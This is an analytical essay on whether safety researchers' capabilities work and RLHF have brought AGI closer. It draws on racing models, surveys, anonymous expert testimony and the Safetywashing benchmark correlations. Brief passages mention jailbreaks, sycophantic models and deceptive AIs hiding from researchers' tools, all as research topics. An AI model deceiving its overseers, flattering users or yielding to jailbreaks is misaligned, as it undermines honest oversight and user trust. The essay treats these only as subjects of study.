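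### When more than one developer can decide

All these models assume a single decision-maker. In reality, several companies and governments may be able to launch, and the first to do so decides for everyone.

This makes mistakes more likely even if every developer is careful. Suppose ten developers each have a system that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten correctly hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

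1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This is called the unilateralist's curse. The decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic mistake, so adding developers makes a bad launch more likely, even if they are careful. Each developer's chance of error would have to be about 1 percent to bring the group's chance back down to 10 percent.

The 65 percent figure assumes that the ten developers judge independently. If they all relied on the same tests and would all make the same mistake, the chance would be only 10 percent. A group veto would reduce the risk far more. If developers could launch only when at least six of the ten independently judged the system safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.015 percent. However, a majority rule needs some way to bind developers who disagree, and a group veto could also block a safe launch.

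Differences in values cause the same problem even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year. A developer who follows Bostrom's person-affecting formula will launch once the risk is below about 19 percent, while one who takes the impersonal view, and accounts for the other existential risks above, will wait until it is below 1 percent. If both can launch, the first developer will do so before the second thinks it is safe enough. A safety technique that reduced the risk from 25 percent to 15 percent could then lead the first developer to launch when the second would consider it reckless.

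#### Racing and cutting corners

Competition may also change how much care developers take. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model in which several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Its speed is its capability minus its precaution level. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its precaution level.

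Teams also differ from a single planner in how they feel about losing. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap of *d* and takes precautions *s*. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*, which would also be the chance that its AI was safe. If it lets the leader win, the AI is safe with probability *s*, but with enmity *e* that result is worth only 1 − *e* to it. It will hold back as long as

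(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore take precautions of at most *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, its AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe. If enmity is 0.5, the chance is 40 percent, and if enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can take every precaution. When two hostile teams are exactly level and know it, neither can take any precautions.

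Ignorance can make the teams safer. The figures below are for complete enmity, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 0.6.

| Chance that the winning AI is safe | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know everyone's capability | 20% | 10% |
| Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | 30% | 12% |

In this model, extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage over the next team. Knowledge of other teams' capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. Openness about capabilities therefore makes AI less safe in the model, though it may have other benefits, such as helping governments anticipate new capabilities.

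This is a problem for Altman's 2015 argument that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, because founding another company adds a team. The model cannot fully represent his case, since it assumes every team has the same enmity and does not allow for a company that would rather lose than cut corners. But such a company would lose to less careful rivals unless it had a large lead.

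Because of the race, the same capabilities work can also have opposite effects at different companies. An engineer who joins the leader widens its lead and gives it more room for precautions, while one who joins the second-place team narrows that lead, even if the team is just as concerned about safety. Either effect may be tiny for a single engineer, and widening the lead helps only if the leader uses the extra room for precautions.

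## What safety researchers say about doing capabilities work

Alignment research sometimes makes AI more capable as a by-product, so alignment researchers have to decide how much that matters. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the results, and a later AE Studio essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, gives some of the percentages.

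| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" | About 70% disagreed |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | About 65% disagreed |
| "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" | Over 60% agreed |

Many people must have rejected the first statement and accepted the third. If 70 percent did one and 60 percent did the other, the share who did both is at least

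70% + 60% − 100% = 30%

These views are compatible because a pause would bind every company at once and might delay AGI by years, whereas a researcher who drops one project delays it by very little. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. Their interpretation is plausible, but they call for a follow-up to find out what researchers actually believe.

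The survey provides less evidence about researchers' views on taking capabilities jobs, because both of its statements about capabilities concern alignment research with side effects on capabilities. Someone could disagree with both statements and still refuse to join a team whose whole purpose is to train more powerful models.

Respondents also misjudged one another. When Berg and colleagues asked what the alignment community believes, respondents expected it to see capabilities and alignment work as incompatible. Perhaps they expected this because people who object to capabilities work write about it more than people who don't. Or perhaps they were right about the community but not typical of it. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong, and the employers they named included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not MIRI, whose founder wants a global ban. The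 respondents did predict one another's research priorities accurately, so they were probably not out of touch in general, but they could still be unusual on this question.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the report, drew a comment from a critic who had abandoned the questionnaire partway through. He expected the questionnaire to attract junior people who put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for over a year. But AE Studio had promised $40 to charity for each eligible response, and one respondent admitted that they had filled in the form mainly to raise money for a training programme and were not sure they counted as an alignment researcher. That respondent found in the published data that about 55 percent of those who had published a paper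 supported a pause, compared with about 75 percent of those who had not. A more senior sample might therefore have been much more evenly split.

Berg and colleagues also tried to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral scores. The score that best predicted views on the pause was how much a person valued individual liberty. Political values may therefore affect people's views on slowing AI whatever their timelines, but the prediction didn't use risk estimates, so it can't show whether values or risk estimates matter more.

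### The 80,000 Hours testimony

Benjamin Hilton's 2023 collection for 80,000 Hours deals directly with jobs. Its eleven respondents are anonymous and numbered 1 to 11. At least one answer treats GPT-4 as a future model, so it was written before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. 80,000 Hours approached people it knew to have a range of views, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as a count, which would reveal little about the field.

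#### Time for alignment research

Expert 3 thinks some alignment problems take serial time, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, so extra researchers can't make up for lost years. In their example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years after AGI arrives before somebody destroys the world.

If AGI is *T* years away and researchers start now, they will have solved *T*/20 of the problem when it arrives. Finishing the rest will take

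10 × (1 − *T*/20) years

This is 5 years or less only if *T* is at least 10. If AGI were nine years away, researchers would finish six months too late.

By the same calculation, shorter timelines don't always strengthen the argument. If AGI is three years away, researchers will still need another eight and a half years when it arrives, and delaying it by a few months won't give them enough time. If it is 30 years away, they will finish ten years before it arrives. A small speed-up does the most harm when researchers would finish at about the time AGI arrives. Since nobody knows how close the two dates will be, a small speed-up in practice adds a small probability that researchers finish too late.

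Expert 3 would be wrong if alignment progress comes mainly from experiments on powerful models, because years without such models would then be worth little. Expert 3 concedes that some of the work will become much easier once AGI exists, but expects other hurdles to remain. Critics of the serial-time argument doubt that theorists can get far without testing their ideas on real systems, since they would have no way to find their mistakes. One test would be whether alignment theory written before today's language models has proved useful for them.

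Expert 3 makes an exception for a team that focuses on alignment, keeps its results private and can tell when a system is unsafe. But the unilateralist's curse applies if several teams believe this about themselves. So Expert 3's rule of thumb is not to advance capabilities, and to keep the work private if there is no alternative to advancing them.

Expert 9 also thinks time is short, and argues that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because they leave more time for safety work and also use that time to do it. The doubling holds only if that person would have sped up capabilities as much as they now advance safety.

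#### The lack of a plan

Expert 5, who sees no plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, says that burning "the capabilities commons" is unacceptable because of its consequences, because of moral duty, and "as a human being". Expert 5 doesn't base this on how much any one person contributes. Replying that somebody else would take the job answers only the objection about consequences.

Expert 5 forbids publishing advances, releasing models or code, and showing off results that draw more people and money into the field. But Expert 5 allows a job in AI at a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research closed, preferably one that clearly states it always will.

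A credible plan would defeat the argument. AE Studio's respondents mostly agreed that current alignment research was not on track to solve the problem, but most would accept alignment research that advances capabilities as a side effect. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. Evidently, a person can think the field lacks an adequate plan without concluding that they should avoid everything that might advance AI. Expert 5 would probably reply that being hopeful doesn't make up for lacking a plan.

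#### The kind of work

Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project does harm. The expert worries about work that removes a plausible bottleneck to AGI, most obviously by making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Better model designs, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) and hardware all do this. Expert 6 thinks such work is probably harmful if researchers publish the results, "but not obviously so". The expert advises against it unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, and does not consider wanting to learn a sufficient reason to do it.

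Most academic machine learning falls outside this category. Expert 6 tells students not to worry, because the vast majority of their projects won't matter much, and to choose whatever will teach them the most.

Expert 2 gives amplification as an example of work with a clear benefit for alignment. In amplification, people use AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check alone. Better assistants improve supervision, but they are also more capable systems. Expert 2 tentatively thinks this research is worth doing on balance, because a complete solution to alignment will need it.

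Expert 6's position depends on forecasts about particular projects, which can be wrong. If a project's eventual uses are impossible to foresee, sorting work into more and less dangerous kinds will not help much. Like Expert 3's position, it also depends on how useful experiments are compared with theory. If researchers need better models to make progress on alignment, removing a bottleneck looks less harmful.

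#### The blurred boundary

Expert 8 goes further, saying the distinction between capabilities and safety is often too fuzzy to guide a career. For example, studying how models behave in unfamiliar situations can make them both safer and more useful. Expert 8 adds that the safety field has repeatedly expanded into areas once considered marginal, such as working out what individual parts of a neural network do. People who train in areas that look like capabilities today may therefore be doing what will count as safety work in a few years.

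AE Studio developed a related idea after its survey. An alignment tax is the extra effort and expense of building an aligned AI system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment techniques make a system more capable, so even companies with no interest in safety will adopt them. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that this training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable.

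One reader objected that the gain comes from rewarding helpful answers, and that the model would probably be even more capable if developers told the judges to ignore harmlessness. Another pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a dangerous AI remains easier to build than a safe one. AE Studio accepted the second point, which matters more, because alignment work that makes today's chatbots more capable does not guarantee that the first very powerful system will be safe.

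*Alignment and capabilities* treats alignment research as a small part of capabilities research, if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful. Faster chips, the programming library PyTorch and the transformer architecture behind modern language models all count as progress in capabilities but not in alignment. Expert 9 similarly says that promising alignment work often advances capabilities, but that capabilities work advances alignment rarely and only by accident. The blurred boundary between the two can therefore justify continuing an alignment project that might make AI more useful, but it is a poor reason to work on faster chips.

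#### Skills and influence

Experts 1 and 10 would prefer slower progress, but they think a junior employee speeds it up so little that what the employee learns will usually matter more. Expert 10 adds that the employee may help the organisation do better safety research or become more influential.

Expert 8 tries to estimate the harm one more capabilities researcher does. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, adding one person to those 6,000 would bring AGI forward by about an hour and a half for each year they worked. Expert 9 disagrees that progress is proportional to headcount, because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of it. A person who contributed a hundred times the average would bring AGI forward by six days a year.

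Both can be right, since most people are not top researchers. But the talent that makes someone valuable to safety also makes them effective at advancing AI, so the people most likely to gain influence also do the most harm when they work on capabilities. Expert 8 doesn't extend the argument to companies or funders, whose decisions move far more than one part in 6,000.

The advice depends partly on seniority. Expert 4, who considers the arguments on each side about equally strong, guesses that a junior person should take a capabilities job to learn, with precautions. Expert 4 supports taking one to lobby for safety only if the role is very senior. Expert 1 is wary of some senior roles, such as raising money for a company, because they speed up AI a great deal and teach little that is useful elsewhere.

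This reasoning would fail if most people who took capabilities jobs to learn never moved to safety work, or if worried employees had no effect on their companies' decisions. The eleven answers contain predictions about both but no data. Several respondents also worried that these jobs might change people's beliefs.

#### Good faith between companies

Expert 11 thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another honestly. If they can, they might agree on rules that prevent many smaller companies from acting recklessly. A person who improves those relationships may therefore do good while working on a capabilities team.

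Expert 11 proposes a unit called a "1% good-faith-contribution." One example is lowering by 1 percent, without deception, a company's estimate of the chance that another company will betray it if the other gets transformative AI first. Expert 11 thinks 1 percent is probably enough to justify the job, 10 percent is more than enough, and 0.1 percent may be too little.

The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives some support to the idea that better relations between rival teams make safe AI more likely. When two teams know each other's capability and the lead is 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.99 raises the chance of a safe AI from 20 percent to 0.2 ÷ 0.99, or about 20.2 percent. A gain of about 0.2 percentage points would be an enormous achievement for one career. But enmity in the model means how much a team minds a rival winning, not how much it suspects the rival of betrayal,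 and few junior engineers can influence either.

It is also very hard to know whether one has made such a contribution. Expert 11 advises people to stay out of capabilities research altogether if they can't judge social situations well enough. Anyone who thinks they can should ask what evidence would show that they had failed. The argument would fail if the leading companies could not keep agreements, or if too many companies reached the frontier for an agreement to hold.

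### Which reasons depend on a person's estimates

None of the eleven respondents gives a probability of catastrophe, but one can still ask whether each conclusion would change if only the timeline or only the risk estimate were different.

| Reason | Would a different timeline change the conclusion? | Would a different risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research needs serial time | Yes | Yes, if the person came to think an unprepared launch was fairly safe |
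| There is no adequate plan | Only if it left time for a plan to appear | Yes |
| Some capabilities work does more harm | Possibly, by changing which bottlenecks matter | Only if the risk became very small |
| The boundary is blurred | No | No |
| Skills and influence outweigh the harm | Yes, because they take years to pay off | Not much |
| Good faith between companies matters most | Yes, if there is too little time to build it | Not much |

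The argument from skills depends little on the risk estimate, because a higher risk increases the harm of speeding up AI and the benefit of later safety work together. Suppose a job multiplies the chance of catastrophe by 1.0001 by bringing AGI closer, and the person later uses skills from the job to do safety work that multiplies it by 0.9998. The product is about 0.9999, so taking the job lowers the risk slightly whether it starts at 10 percent or 50 percent.

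People who agree on p(doom) will still choose differently if one thinks the second multiplier is 0.9998 and the other thinks it is 1. Risk estimates still matter to career choices, because someone with a very low estimate has less reason to care about either multiplier and more reason to choose the job they would enjoy, or the one whose products would help people soonest.

### An engineer with two offers

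Suppose an engineer starting her career has two offers from the same frontier AI company, one from a team that makes training more efficient and one from a team that does safety research.

Expert 3 would tell her to turn down the efficiency team, because its work uses up time that alignment research needs. Expert 6 would too, because training efficiency is the main example of a bottleneck. Expert 1 doesn't object to someone so junior taking a capabilities job, but advises people to ask about safety teams before assuming they have to do capabilities work. If both jobs would suit her and teach her about as much, the safety team is the better choice on all three views.

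They diverge if the safety offer falls through and her alternative is ordinary software work. Say that two years on the efficiency team would make her 20 percent more productive during ten later years of safety research. (Apart from Expert 8's 6,000, these numbers are invented.) She gains the equivalent of two researcher-years. If she contributes one part in 6,000 of AI progress, her two years bring AGI forward by 2/6,000 of a year, or about three hours. If 1,000 people work on safety, each of them loses that time, and the total loss is

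1,000 × 2/6,000 ≈ 0.33 researcher-years

On these numbers, Expert 1 is right and she should take the job. But one part in 6,000 is an average over a conference where most people were not working on bottlenecks. The loss equals her gain if her work matters six times as much as the average. If it matters ten times as much, the loss rises to 3.3 researcher-years, which is more than she gains, and Expert 6 is right.

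If she expects AGI in 2033, like the median Summit respondent, she will have five years for safety research after her two years of training, instead of ten. The gain then falls to one researcher-year, and the job stops being worthwhile if her work matters more than three times as much as average.

Expert 3 would reject the comparison because it relies on extra researchers making up for lost calendar time. If the important problems are serial, so that each step depends on the one before, no number of extra researchers can replace that time. Expert 1 recognises a similar condition, and says the advice would probably change for someone who thought that advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month did good.

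### The precautions supporters attach

Several respondents who support taking these jobs also worry about how the jobs affect people. Expert 4 can imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and coming to think the danger is exaggerated without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 recommends keeping friends who worry about existential risk and continuing to read new research on it, and would oppose taking the job without these precautions.

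Expert 1 suggests alternating between AI companies and other places, such as academic groups or organisations that work only on safety. Researchers learn different things in each, and those who stay in a comfortable job with regular promotions can end up postponing the safety work indefinitely. Expert 10 warns people not to become financially or psychologically unable to leave, which may be hard to avoid at a company that pays partly in equity. Expert 10 also says employees should watch what the company does and speak up when they are uncomfortable, but spend at least 95 percent of their time doing their own job well, because criticism has more force from a strong performer.

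These precautions are sensible but weak, since most of them rely on the employee to notice the problem. A person whose views have drifted will probably think they just understand AI better now. Employees would be safer writing down in advance what the company would have to do to make them leave, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

Secrecy is a different kind of precaution because it limits the harm even if the employee's judgement changes. Experts 3, 5 and 6 want researchers to keep some advances private, though Expert 6 cautions that such safeguards can be brittle and reduce the benefit to alignment. Expert 3 expects that most teams that promise to become secretive later will publish a trail of clues first, perhaps because they need publications to recruit good people. A junior employee rarely decides what the company publishes, and keeping an advance inside the company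 does not stop the company from using it.

As a way around this, Expert 11 suggests that the rare person with an idea that would bring AGI forward by six months consider not telling their employer. That might well be the right choice, but it is awkward for someone who took the job to build good faith.

### Current career advice

80,000 Hours used the anonymous answers and a follow-up survey to write a career review. An early version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, gives the overall recommendation "it's complicated". It says that such a job may be the best way for some readers to do good, but that some roles might be very harmful.

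80,000 Hours rewrote its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in 2024 to set out the arguments on each side more clearly. The review says that several of the organisation's other career reviews recommend working at these companies because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. It calls such a job an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but says that the job's impact is hard to assess and that people should probably avoid some roles. This is close to Expert 6's position, with more emphasis on the role than on the employer.

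Later advice has often been about safety jobs at the same companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025) lists talented colleagues, mentorship and career capital among the reasons to join a frontier company. Experts 1 and 10 defend capabilities jobs with much the same reasons, so these reasons alone are not enough to choose between a safety team and a capabilities team.

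Other advisers tell promising engineers not to join even the safety teams. They argue that no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, that one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that a confidentiality agreement might stop a researcher from taking a discovery elsewhere. The second argument also implies that one engineer would probably barely worsen the odds of a good outcome. The confidentiality argument is stronger, and it conflicts with the usual advice to keep capability advances secret. The ideal employer would keep its capabilities research private and share its safety research, and an applicant can ask about both.

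Surveys since 2024 add little about the choice to do capabilities work. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?* reports a poll of 14 researchers and a larger group of forum users, but its published findings cover topics such as compassion in AI systems and whether deceptive AIs can hide from researchers' tools, and none concerns capabilities jobs.

The 2023 advice may also be out of date. Expert 8 thought that shortening timelines "today" did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being well placed when the critical period came. Someone who believes AGI will arrive in 2033 had ten years left when Expert 8's answer appeared and has seven now, so they would have less time to use what they learn in the same job.

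## Whether safety researchers' work has sped AI up

The best-documented case for judging whether safety research has sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed this training method between 2017 and 2020, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually also to imitate good answers written by people. The model gives several answers to the same request, and human judges pick the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, and if two answers are *d* points apart,

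P(a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore be preferred in about 73 percent of comparisons. Finally, the developers gradually adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, which keeps the method affordable.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his part in this. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He expected simple versions to have serious problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of everything an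 AI does. But the remedies he hoped for, such as amplification and debate (in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge), also require training on expensive human judgements.

Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real rather than simulated human feedback from the start. An early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up paper made the method look ready for use in products, and some of the team began that work. In late 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model for developers, and released ChatGPT a few days later. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months.

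### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that RLHF would have come soon anyway. Companies needed a way to make models do what customers wanted, and cruder methods, such as training on examples of good conversations, worked nearly as well. He adds that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so the progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total.

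He also thinks alignment researchers need practice on real systems. Few people will listen to a warning about a subtle flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF, and researchers who have built it can check whether the flaw exists. If the field avoided everything useful, its researchers would have little engineering experience when they tried to implement their own ideas.

Events have weakened the argument from practice somewhat. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He concedes that researchers could have worked on other things and waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He also thinks RLHF is the wrong target for critics, who would have a better case that safety researchers did harm by helping to train large language models at all.

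### From ten billion dollars to weeks

A critic who replied to the post estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of research investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. The critic attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, the only substantial difference they could see between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.

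Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. The critic explained that it was a share of all AI investment in 2023, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. That makes $10 billion a rise of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His guess for the ChatGPT release as a whole was one to four weeks.

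The critic's own guess was 8 to 16 weeks. They thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and so had perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar. They also thought ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

A rough formula shows what these guesses depend on:

days gained = 365 × *s* × *e* × *Y*

Here *s* is the proportional rise in investment, *Y* is the number of years it lasts, and *e* is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each extra 1 percent of investment. Suppose investment rises by 3 percent for one year and *e* is 0.5. AGI then comes about 5.5 days sooner, which fits Christiano's "less than a week". The table changes one assumption at a time. (The values of *e* and *Y* are illustrative.)

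| Assumption changed | Days gained |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| Investment rises by 2%, or by 5% | 3.7, or 9.1 |
| *e* is 0.3, or 1 | 3.3, or 11 |
| Each new dollar does 3 times as much, or 5 times | 16, or 27 |
| The rise lasts 3 months, or 10 years | 1.4, or 55 |

The length of the rise matters most, changing the answer by a factor of 40 between three months and ten years. It depends on how soon some other product would have drawn in the same money. Christiano thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. If he is right, the true figure is near the bottom of the table.

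Apart from the date itself, the critic worried most that ChatGPT may have brought more companies into the race and made AI harder to regulate. The formula omits this effect. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, the winner takes fewer precautions when there are more competitors, so the harm could be much greater than the loss of a few days suggests.

#### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

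Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to factors other than RLHF. It was free and easy to use, OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, and few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were. As evidence, he cited text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on the answers human reviewers rated highest, without a reward model. In the direct comparisons he had seen, the RLHF version was only modestly better than that model.

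The critic later countered by citing Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Others thought Microsoft might have trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

The two comparisons don't necessarily conflict. Tests on ordinary requests measure how good a model's usual answers are, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares about its worst answers, especially the ones it gives when users try to provoke it. RLHF could improve the usual answers only slightly and still make a company willing to release a chatbot it would otherwise have held back.

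### Whether somebody else would have done it

A piece of work is replaceable if somebody else would soon have done it anyway. Its effect on the date of AGI is then only the head start it gave. (Whether this also excuses the person who does the work is a separate, moral question.)

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic was unconvinced because Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Better evidence would be a laboratory that developed RLHF independently of Christiano and his colleagues. The critic knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory that had done so except Anthropic, which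 former OpenAI employees had founded.

Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference to alignment either, and if they wouldn't have, he sped up AI. Christiano replied that most scientific work has its effect by getting something done sooner or in a different way. This answers the objection, because a year's head start can help alignment researchers more than releasing a product a year earlier does harm. But if he discounts the harm because others would have developed RLHF anyway, he has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

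Three weeks later, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to both this argument and the one about overhang in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The company disputes replaceability on the grounds that few people were working at the forefront of machine learning and there was little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so obvious ideas could go unused for years. It adds that progress is roughly exponential for a time, so a small early gain can bring a lethal AGI much closer.

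Exponential growth alone doesn't have this effect. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 1 percent moves the curve forward by

log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 years

or about five days. The difference in capability keeps growing, but the difference in time stays at five days, however early the gain came. A small advance has a larger effect if it also makes later progress faster. For instance, if AGI is ten years away and the growth rate rises permanently by 1 percent, AGI comes about 36 days sooner. ChatGPT may have raised the growth rate by attracting investors, so Conjecture's conclusion could be right for that case even though its graph does not establish it.

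Conjecture also objects that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. This is correct, and it weakens the defense that one person's contribution is small. Ten researchers who each bring AGI forward by four days together bring it forward by nearly six weeks.

### Whether slowing down stores up a jump

Christiano's other main argument is about overhang. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He makes the same argument about money, and would much rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A developer that can raise $100 billion could suddenly increase its spending a hundredfold from $1 billion, but only tenfold from $10 billion.

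He cares about the speed of the last stage of AI development because he expects most of the effective safety work to happen then, on systems close to being dangerous. He thinks such effects together cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

Conjecture replies that using up an overhang is itself capabilities progress. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick. When it became widely known, AI companies trained their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable. On this account, AI progress was considerably slower because so few people knew about the trick.

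The example also fits Christiano's description, since progress was slow while the trick was obscure and quick once it became widely known. They disagree about how much of the lost time the later rush makes up for. If it makes up for nearly all of it, keeping quiet gains little time and makes progress more abrupt. If it makes up for half, a two-year delay still delays AGI by a year. Some overhangs might never be used up, if nobody finds the trick before a different approach makes it irrelevant.

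What happened after ChatGPT is only weak evidence for either side. If its release had mainly used up an overhang, growth after the burst of attention should have been slower than it would otherwise have been. Through 2026 companies kept increasing their spending and models kept improving, with no obvious lull. The dates researchers gave in the AI Impacts surveys also kept moving earlier. But nobody can observe how fast AI would have grown from 2023 to 2026 if OpenAI had released ChatGPT later, and Christiano could say it would have grown faster still.

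His point about spending has held up better. Companies that already spend heavily have less room to multiply their budgets suddenly, which reduces that overhang. But the same spending has filled data centres with chips, which may add to another overhang, because a much better algorithm could use all of them at once.

### What one more researcher adds

Christiano gives an unusually specific estimate of his own effect, which he calls a wild guess. He thinks his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not one of the top ten. He puts the effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress over that period, and says it may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree. At 0.3 percent for four years,

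0.003 × 4 × 365 ≈ 4.4 days

or about 26 hours for each year of work. That is roughly 18 times Expert 8's hour and a half for an average researcher, but less than a fifth of the six days for someone a hundred times as productive.

Even the hour and a half may be too high, because it assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. When interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* asked AI researchers how much faster several years' worth of progress would come in a hypothetical scenario, most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. If a 1 percent increase in researchers speeds up progress by only 0.3 percent (an invented figure), the average researcher brings AGI forward by less than half an hour a year.

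If experiments are the main constraint on progress, money for chips matters more than extra staff. RLHF's largest effect on the date of AGI may then have come from the investors ChatGPT attracted, rather than from what other researchers learned from the method. Safety researchers would find that effect harder to foresee, because they can usually tell whether a method will make a model better at mathematics, but not whether it will be used in a hugely successful product.

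### Whether tests can separate safety from capability

A safety researcher could avoid much of this problem by working on properties that don't improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these properties. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how those scores correlated with the models' results on a range of safety tests. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models tend to be safer by that test.

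| Safety property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | HarmBench | −0.31 |
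| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half the safety tests largely tracked capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The tests of human preference, which is what RLHF trains for, were about as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present general improvements of this kind as progress on safety.

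The choice of measure can matter as much as the property being measured. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. The RMS calibration error in the table measures only calibration. The Brier score, another common measure, also improves when a model is right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96.

These correlations show that more capable models do better on some safety tests. That would be true even if no safety researcher had ever made a model more capable, so the correlations can't show whether safety research speeds up AI. A more direct test is to compare the same model before and after a safety technique is applied. The 2022 Anthropic results that AE Studio cited come from this kind of comparison for RLHF, and the effect on capability depended on the model's size.

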